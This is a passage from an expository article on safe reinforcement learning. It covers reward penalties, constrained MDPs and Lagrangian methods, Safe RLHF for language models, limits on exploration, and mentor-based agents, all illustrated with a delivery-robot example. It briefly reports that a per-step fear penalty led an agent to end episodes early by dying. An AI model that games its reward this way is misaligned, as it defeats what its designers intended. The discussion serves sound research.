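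A 2024 poster for *ROSARL* revises the claim. It defines the ideal penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task reward, and gives only lower and upper bounds for it. It also states that finding the ideal penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can find it efficiently in every case. The delivery robot example is consistent with the revised claim, since its true threshold of −90 is just above the formula's −100. The project's code page still describes the penalty as a strict bound.

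C and D are unknown at the start, so the agent estimates the penalty from its own value estimates while it learns the task. The first experiments used a small grid with lava in it. When the researchers set the reward for entering the lava by hand, at values from −5 to 0, the harshest values slowed learning and the mildest led to unsafe policies. The learned penalty gave a good balance between learning speed and safety. The researchers then replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, raising the probability of replacement from 0 to 0.5. The agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started right beside the lava.

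A harder test used a version of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Two methods that limit a separate cost, with the limit set to 0, learned to collect reward quickly on short runs that were likely to end in a collision. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but returns were lower. In the original version, which the theory does not cover, every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the agent touches a hazard. There, the learned penalty again gave safer exploration than the alternatives, but the agent struggled to earn reward.

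The same team has since simplified the method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026). The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This adds no new settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and in their experiments agents learned safe policies for complex continuous control tasks. It might not work for the delivery robot. If the robot's estimates are accurate and run from 0 to 9, the penalty is 9, and the short path is still worth 8.1. If the estimates swing up and down after each trip, they would cover a wider range and the penalty might exceed 10, but the robot's safety would then depend on errors in its own learning.

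### Penalties on predicted risk

Like intrinsic fear, later methods penalize the agent for predicted danger as well as for actual disasters. If the prediction were perfect, the robot would receive a penalty of 0.1λ on every trip by the short path instead of λ on one trip in ten, so the path would still be worth 9 − 0.1λ on average. But the robot would get the warning on every trip, including those that end well, and a good predictor can extend the warning to states the robot has never visited.

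In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to distinguish the states and actions that preceded violations from a random sample of everything the agent has done. This avoids labelling anything as definitely safe, which is hard to establish because a state that has caused no harm so far may still do so. They use the classifier to calculate the probability p that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract λp from the reward. They also stop an episode early when p rises above a threshold of 0.9.

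λ must be large enough that the best possible unsafe episode earns less than the worst possible safe one. The calculation of this minimum assumes that predicted risk rises linearly as a violation approaches. For a 100-step episode that starts with no risk, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, λ must exceed about 18. The program raises λ during training if new violations show that it needs to be higher.

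Zhang and Guo tested their method on the same four kinds of simulated robot and found it about as good as SMBPO overall, slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. Unlike SMBPO, it doesn't need a model of the environment. They acknowledge that the agent will inevitably reach unsafe states early on, since the classifier has nothing else to learn from.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to remove that last drawback. They took inspiration from how young animals learn fear from their parents. Their method uses a neural network with an external memory. Before training, they show it 38 short sequences that approach a fatal state and 38 that do not. During training, the network compares the agent's last three observations with these examples, and the agent receives a penalty when their similarity to the dangerous ones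 passes a threshold. The agent can therefore learn to avoid death without dying first, but someone must supply examples of what to avoid in that particular environment.

They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated street where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, earns a reward only at the goal, and gets no signal when it dies except that the episode ends. Each episode lasts at most 150 steps, so a longer average episode suggests fewer deaths.

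| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 115 | 0 | not given |
| Penalty for resembling a single dangerous image | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Penalty for resembling a sequence, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Same, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Same, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

With the low and middle thresholds, the agent survived somewhat longer but almost never reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame the learning algorithm, which explores poorly and did not find the goal without a penalty either. An earlier method that starts from a known optimal policy averages 0.769 on this task.

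The penalty based on a single image encouraged the agent to die, although it was meant to teach the agent to avoid death. It subtracted a little reward at every step, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early, and dying was the quickest way to do that.

### Does safety belong in the reward?

Supporters of penalties would deny that they distort the reward. Many of them start from the reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. On this view, a designer who is unhappy with a robot that crashes on one trip in ten has written the wrong reward. The value of 9 for the short path left out something the designer cares about, and a penalty adds it. The agent then optimises the real objective, so there is no reason to preserve the original reward values.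 The *ROSARL* poster concludes that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely.

This approach has merit, partly because the line between the task reward and safety is often arbitrary. For example, the standard simulated hopping robot earns a bonus at every step for not having fallen over. Thomas and colleagues had to remove this bonus so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective. Penalties can also compete with methods that treat safety separately. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the safety constraints in Safety Gym and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm.

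A penalty also makes a trade-off explicit. A designer who sets λ to 1,000 declares a crash as bad as losing 100 short-path deliveries. If the robot accepts a one-in-a-million risk of crashing to save time, it is acting as that penalty implies, and people who drive to work accept similar trade-offs.

This is a strong argument about what an ideal reward would contain, but it is weaker as practical advice because it assumes the designer can rewrite the reward and knows what numbers to put in. A company may use one reward function for many robots and tasks. Suppose it sets a crash penalty of 15, which keeps the robot on the long path, and then raises the reward for urgent parcels delivered by the short path from 10 to 12. The short path is now worth 10.8 − 1.5 = 9.3, so the robot goes back to taking it and sometimes crashes. The penalty would have to exceed 28 to prevent this, although crashes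 have become neither more likely nor more harmful. A penalty large enough for every task reward in a known range would avoid the need for such adjustments, but it brings back the difficulties of large penalties.

Re-tuning gets harder with each additional kind of harm. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) observes that, without careful reward tuning, agents struggle to learn to perform well when several safety requirements apply at once and may conflict, as in driving. If each requirement has its own penalty, changing one penalty can upset the balance among the others.

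A penalised return is also harder to interpret. With λ at 10, an average of 8 may come from a robot that never crashes or from one that crashes on every tenth trip. The company can tell them apart by counting crashes separately from the task reward. It can then set a limit on crashes directly, without choosing a penalty for each one.

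## Keeping safety as a separate constraint

A company that wants to limit crashes directly can state its problem as a constrained MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with two additions: a cost function c, which measures harm at each step, and a limit d on the expected total. If J(π) is the expected task return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

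For the delivery robot, a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so J_C is the probability of crashing on a trip. Suppose the company accepts crashes on up to 5% of trips. A robot that takes the short path on a fraction p of its trips crashes on 0.1p of them and earns 9p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + p on average. The limit means p can be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes each path half the time and earns 8.5 on average.

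### A penalty that adjusts itself

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they can't handle the limit as it stands. The usual remedy is to combine the two quantities in a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

To see why this helps, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest task return within the limit.

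An algorithm approximates this contest by repeating two steps.

1. It holds λ fixed and improves the policy. Since λd is the same for every policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc in place of r, as long as rewards and costs have the same discount factor.
2. It measures the cost of the current policy and updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C(π), and the update moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The penalty therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

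Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 10, the company updates λ after every round of 100 trips, and the measured crash rate always equals the expected one. On the short path, λ then rises by 10 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.5 a round. After 21 rounds it reaches 10.5, and the robot switches to the long path. The next update lowers λ to 10, where the penalised values of the two paths are equal. If the robot prefers the short path in a tie, λ goes back up to 10.5, and the robot keeps switching paths every round. In the long run it crashes on 5% of trips and earns 8.5, and nobody had to work out the value 10 beforehand.

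### Whether the task reward is unchanged

A constrained MDP keeps the task reward as the designer wrote it, and the aim is the best safe return. But an agent trained with the Lagrangian also learns from a penalty for crashes. By the time the robot starts to alternate, it receives about −10 for a crash, while the designer's function gives 0. This violates the requirement to leave the task reward unchanged.

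Training on r − λc changes the task reward, but other algorithms for the same problem leave it unchanged. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that training on r − λc is also slow to adapt, because the agent has to relearn all its Q-values after a large change in λ. The paper describes an alternative from 2022 in which the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost, and uses λ only to choose actions. This agent learns from the unedited reward, much as in policy invariant explicit shaping, but λ does not have to fade to zero. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used method from 2017, also avoids penalising the reward. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) explains that CPO enforces the cost limit approximately at every policy update and bounds how far each update can move the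 policy.

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, however, would generally count the constraints as part of the base objective, the goal that the designer trains the agent to pursue, only specified slightly differently. On this view, constrained optimisation belongs more with reward design than with safe exploration, although it also restricts exploration to some extent. This seems right for the delivery robot, because a company that caps crashes at 5% has changed what it wants from the robot. The robot earns 8.5 instead of 9 as a result, whether the cap is part of the reward function or separate from it. Even so, the company may not be able to express the same goal as a reward.

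### Why a limit is not a fixed penalty in disguise

With a fixed penalty of λ per crash, a robot that takes the short path on a fraction p of its trips earns

8 + p − 0.1pλ = 8 + p(1 − λ/10)

This is a straight line in p, so if λ is above or below 10, the robot should take the same path every time. If λ is exactly 10, the line is flat and every mixture is equally good, so no fixed λ makes the half-and-half policy the only best one.

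Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the rest as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the task. But if the designer turns the requirements into weighted rewards, the best policy violates at least one requirement, unless both weights equal 1, when all policies are equally good.

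The failure is surprising because constrained MDPs have no duality gap: if the policy maximises L for each λ, the lowest of those maximum values equals the best return within the limit. For the robot, that value occurs at λ = 10, where L = 8 + 10 × 0.05 = 8.5. The penalty therefore gives the correct return but doesn't identify the policy that achieves it. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy in a constrained MDP often has to randomise, in which case the right λ must make more than one policy tie for the highest L.

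An engineer therefore cannot simply stop training and keep the latest policy, because only alternating between the policies both meets the limit and earns 8.5. If the company stops updating λ after a round on the short path, the robots it releases will crash on 10% of trips. If it stops a round later, they will never crash but will earn only 8.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep the alternation going after training. They make λ part of the state, so that the agent learns in advance what to do at every value of λ. While the agent works, λ continues to rise and fall, acting as a memory of how far above or below its limits the agent has been so far. They prove that the long-run average then satisfies the limits with probability 1 and that the return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from its limit. In a simulation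 with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

Knowing the right response to each λ in advance also shortens the delays. In ordinary training on the three-place task, λ passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000, and λ kept rising in between. *CSPO* (2026) likewise observes that standard Lagrangian updates may overshoot and oscillate, and proposes scaling each correction by how sensitive the constraint is to changes in the policy.

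Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about rewards that depend only on the current state and action. One such reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective built from several only when that objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. An objective of the form "maximise one quantity while another stays above a threshold" does not amount to a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

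Under the 5% cap in the delivery robot example, policies improve as p rises from 0 to 0.5, but every policy with p above 0.5 is worse than any of these. A reward that depends only on the path and its outcome can't produce this ranking, because the expected reward is a straight line in p and can't rise and then fall.

This result depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate note that a suitable reward always exists if the designer only wants a particular policy to be optimal, and that policy has no randomness and does not change over time. They require the whole ranking to match because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters too. The limitation matters less for a company that wants no crashes at all. With d = 0, the best policy is to take the long path every time, and any fixed penalty above 10 produces it.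 Constraints can express more than penalties mainly when the designer tolerates some harm.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted the Lagrangian method to modern algorithms that use one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. Their method, RCPO, updates the two networks and the weight on the constraint penalty at three different speeds.

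1. The critic, a network that estimates future reward minus λ times future cost, learns fastest.
2. The actor, the network that contains the policy, moves more slowly towards actions that the critic rates highly.
3. The penalty λ changes slowest of all, in response to the measured cost.

The separation lets each part update as if the slower ones were fixed. In the proof, all step sizes shrink during training, and the steps for λ become negligible compared with those for the policy.

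RCPO can also handle limits that a critic cannot learn directly, such as a limit on a robot's average torque over an episode. The critic learns from the discounted sum of the torque, while the true average determines λ. The convergence theorem then also requires that the policy satisfy the true limit wherever small changes to it can no longer reduce the discounted sum. This is plausible for torque, since a robot that applies none minimizes the sum and meets the limit. If the condition holds, RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one. Otherwise, it may settle on a policy that exceeds the limit.

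The main experiments used six simulated robots whose average torque was supposed to stay below 25% to prolong the life of their motors. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with agents trained on fixed penalties. Each cell gives the average torque, then the task reward.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
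| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

No fixed penalty worked for all six robots. A λ of 0.1 left Swimmer well over the limit but reduced HalfCheetah's reward to almost nothing. RCPO kept three robots within the limit, while the other three slightly exceeded it. On most robots, it earned more reward than the fixed penalties that met the limit. Its advantage on Ant was small, and Tessler and colleagues say it is unclear which method did better on Hopper.

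RCPO did much worse on Walker2d. The agent with no penalty was already within the limit, using 24.6% torque and earning a reward of 3,364, so the right value of λ was 0. RCPO earned 592 and still ended slightly over the limit. An agent that uses too much torque early on will drive λ up, and the higher penalty may then trap it in a poor policy. Tessler and colleagues warn that large fixed penalties can cause a similar problem by making an agent ignore the task at the start of training.

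"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" also includes a table comparing RCPO with other methods, and two of its headings resemble the three demands. One is "requires no prior knowledge", which RCPO, CPO and fixed penalties all meet but a 2018 method that corrects unsafe actions does not. Prior knowledge here excludes the cost function and the limit, which the designer has to supply for every method.

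The other heading is "reward agnostic", a property that RCPO and CPO have but fixed penalties do not. Tessler and colleagues define it as insensitivity to the scale of the reward. A fixed crash penalty can stop working when rewards go up, as it did with the urgent parcels. If the company multiplies all the delivery robot's rewards by 10, an adaptive λ rises to 100. This takes ten times as long if the step size stays the same, and the robot keeps crashing in the meantime. Being reward agnostic is useful, but it is weaker than leaving the reward alone, since RCPO trains on r − λc throughout.

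### What a limit on the average allows

The capped robot crashes on an average of one trip in twenty by design, which is too often if a crash can kill someone. An average can also hide very uneven results. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 satisfies a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

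They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of each policy's ten worst episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most policies' mean cost over all episodes also exceeded the limit. On the one task where they tried all five algorithms, three had returns of about 25 with mean costs of 47 to 52. CPO had a mean cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9 and its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 139.

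Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. On the navigation tasks with many hazards, the return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. But on two tasks with simulated running robots, even a plain Lagrangian succeeded when they trained it with a lower limit than the real one. They suggest that the worst cases can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. The delivery robot can do this, because the long path gives it 8 every time.

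Other formulations replace the average with something stronger. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state, since an agent that has nearly used up its budget should act differently from one that has not. The agent pays a penalty only when an episode's total exceeds its limit c_max. An infinite penalty rules out such episodes altogether. To keep their probability at or below α, it is enough that

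λ ≥ (J* − J_safe) / (α · c_max)

where J* is the best return with no limit and J_safe is the best return if no episode may exceed it. For the robot, let c_max be just under 1, so that any crash exceeds it. With α at 5%, the formula requires a λ of about (9 − 8)/0.05 = 20. The robot then always takes the long path, which satisfies the limit but gives up the extra 0.5 that the mixture would earn. It also learns from a penalised reward, as before.

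None of this prevents harm while the agent is learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists which methods are proven safe and at what stage. Among methods that limit expected total cost, RCPO, CPO and the common Lagrangian methods have no such proof, several less widely used algorithms are proven safe once they have converged, and only a few are proven safe during training. Two methods that aim to keep total cost within the limit with probability 1 also guarantee it only after convergence. Most of the guarantees during training belong to methods that limit harm at every step.

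The delivery robot shows why the Lagrangian method is weak here. Because λ starts at 0, it can reach the necessary level only if the robot exceeds the crash limit. In the first 21 rounds, the robot makes 2,100 trips and crashes 210 times, twice as often as the limit allows. The later alternation spreads the 105 extra crashes over more trips but never makes up for them. A smaller η gives a tighter guarantee on the return under Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem, but λ climbs more slowly. With η at 0.1 instead of 10, the robot would have about 10,000 extra crashes before λ reached 10. The company could instead start λ at a high value, but that brings back the difficulties of choosing a large penalty.

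### Helpful and harmless language models

Engineers also use constrained learning to train language models. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict (refusing to answer, for example, is usually harmless but rarely helpful).

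In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses a score above 0. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

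Dai and colleagues first required that no response have a cost above 0. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted λ, the weight on the cost, during training. They compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The five most extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the two moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adaptive λ.

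After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, devised for ranking chess players. Not all of these improvements are due to the constraint, since each round also added new human judgments, and from the second round on researchers added prompts on which earlier versions had failed.

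The approach remains in use. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' public reward and cost models to test a new algorithm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead returns to a fixed penalty.

Two other successors address particular weaknesses of the Lagrangian method. The first weakness is that training may end with the limit unmet. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then test it on held-out prompts. The program returns the model only if the test establishes, with the chosen confidence, that the average cost is within the limit. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate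 of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. In single runs at five different limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

The safer model was also more helpful. GPT-4 compared the responses of two versions of a small Llama model on 100 new prompts:

| Quality judged | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

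The other successor, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged, so it needs no retraining when the limit changes. The program first sets λ using a small sample of prompts. The model then generates several responses to each new prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest r − λc. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

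Their theory also removes the tie that makes fixed penalties fail for the delivery robot. Like most RLHF, it subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the policy π moves away from a reference policy π_ref. For each λ there is then exactly one best policy,

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β]

where x is the prompt, y is the response and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes each path half the time and β is 1. With no penalty, it takes the short path on 73% of trips. With λ at 10 the figure is 50%, and with λ at 20 it is 27%. The average cost falls smoothly as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value that meets the limit, and one fixed penalty now yields the half-and-half policy. The robot randomises only because the objective now also rewards staying close to a policy that does.

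Both successors still limit the average cost. A model could give 99 responses with a cost of −1 and one, such as instructions for a weapon, with a cost of 50. Its average cost would be −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0.

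## Limiting exploration without forbidding it

A cap on expected cost already limits exploration without forbidding it. A delivery robot that may crash on only 5% of trips can't take the short path every time, but it can still take it sometimes. Forbidding exploration would confine the agent, for the rest of its training, to actions whose consequences it already knows. For example, a company could teach the robot the long path and never let it try another.

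### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a ban on particular actions in particular states. Shields impose such bans, and the agent can still try everything else.

Another approach is to let the agent go wherever it can probably come back from. Most exploration methods with proven guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A single return policy has to achieve this across all the environments the agent considers possible, because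 the agent may not be able to tell which one it is in.

A list of banned actions cannot express this limit. Suppose a company won't replace its delivery robot if it crashes, and the robot has a 0.9 probability of returning from each trip by the short path. The probability that it returns from every trip is 0.81 for two trips and 0.73 for three. If δ is 0.8 and the company recalls the robot after its last trip, two trips are safe but three are not, even though the robot takes the same actions on every trip.

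Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. Their method plans with average transition probabilities and subtracts a correction wherever the agent is unsure of them. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them.

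| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety requirement can therefore increase exploration when an agent without one would quickly get trapped. Without the correction for uncertainty, the rover did as badly as the one with no safety requirement, even with δ at 0.98. The rover began with satellite height measurements, which are domain knowledge.

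A limit can also loosen as the agent learns. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent starts in a region known to be safe and adds a new state only when nearby measurements indicate that it is safe. Suppose safety has to be at least 1 on some scale and can change by at most 0.5 per metre. If the agent is confident that safety at one spot is at least 3, it can add everything within 4 metres. With high probability, it then never enters an unsafe state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* proves that a similar method explores all of the environment that the agent can reach safely. But the agent may never reach a safe area that lies beyond a dangerous one.

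Exploring only in simulation lets the agent try anything, but the agent learns only about the dangers and opportunities that the simulator contains. If the designer wrongly gives the short path a high crash rate, more practice in the simulator will not correct the mistake.

Finally, the agent can ask a mentor for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks when its current state is too far from those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. If the mentor's policy is learnable and the mentor's advice carries over to similar states, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach 0 as runs get longer. This holds without resets and with infinitely many states. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gave an earlier performance guarantee of this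 kind for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment.

### The argument against a permanent ban

The case for the second demand rests on three premises.

1. An action the agent has not tried may be better than all those it has.
2. The agent can discover this only by trying the action or by getting information about it from elsewhere.
3. A permanent ban prevents the trial and stays in force whatever the agent learns from elsewhere.

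The agent may therefore keep a worse policy forever. Suppose the company believes the short path has a 10% crash rate, but it is actually safe. Each trip would then earn 10 on the short path and 8 on the long path, so the ban reduces the reward by 2 per trip, or 2,000 over a thousand trips. The robot's experience would not reveal the error, because each trip on the long path earns 8, as the company expects.

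The first premise is hard to deny in an unfamiliar environment, but it establishes only a possibility. If the untried action might kill someone, giving up 2 per trip may be reasonable. The second premise allows for mentors, simulators and evidence from similar states. So the argument shows only that a ban should be open to revision, not that an agent should try every action.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the tension between safety and learning in a simple model. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining does not reveal what committing would have earned, so an agent that always abstains is safe but never learns where it could have gained. An agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar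 inputs are common enough. The paper's algorithm commits only on fairly familiar inputs, and only where the evidence has not shown that committing is harmful. Its average loss per round, compared with the best choices, shrinks to 0 if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards.

An agent may also stop exploring without any ban. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the switch never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls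 below 1%. Another try then has an expected value below 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent does better to stop. This is compatible with the second demand, which concerns only what the agent is allowed to try.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

The strongest argument against unlimited exploration is a theorem in the same paper. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts for ever in an environment that never resets. Any environment is possible as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the value V of a policy is its expected return from the present step on, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

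V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

where h_t is everything that has happened before step t and V* is the best value attainable from there. This standard is lenient about past mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal, since nothing better is open to it.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The delivery robot satisfies this because, with its rewards divided by 10, its best path is worth only 0.9. If the short path were perfectly safe, it would earn 1 on every trip and the assumption would fail. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption.

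The main step is to show that the agent has to try everything again and again. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the robot has endless opportunities to take the short path but takes it only 20 times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the robot takes the short path for the 21st time, and then pays 1 at every step for ever. A program can compute this environment too, so the robot must also become optimal there.
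3. The robot never makes a 21st attempt. Its experience is therefore the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, a 21st attempt would always have a value of 1, while the robot's own value stays clearly below 1. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal.

The same reasoning applies to any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 0 as N grows. If each attempt has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 44 attempts is less than 1%.

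The agent can survive forever only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself. They conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose gap closes only on average over time.

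"Incapacitated" can cover mild cases. If the company closed the short path, the robot could no longer crash but would still deliver parcels. The standard of optimality is also extreme, since it requires the agent to allow for a paradise that begins on the 21st attempt. Most agents in use don't meet this standard, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For example, an ε-greedy agent whose exploration rate falls as 1/t can miss features of the environment that appear more and more rarely. A simpler calculation may still apply to such agents. With ε fixed at 0.1, a robot that otherwise keeps to the long path takes the short one by chance often enough to crash after 200 trips on average.

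The theorem rules out guaranteeing that an agent will be optimal in every computable environment if it also has to stay safe in a dangerous one. The designer has to exclude some environments in advance or accept a weaker performance guarantee.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues choose the weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs about the environment. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from watching. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. Its value approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

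They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

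Mentee gives up the guarantee of optimality. If the mentor never takes the short path, Mentee may never learn that the path is safe. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this remaining danger by making the agent wary of anything new. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent learns from experience that familiar situations don't lead to −L, but it can't be sure of this in a novel situation. Because it already earns close to the most it thinks possible, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. The method leaves the task reward unchanged, as the first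 demand requires.

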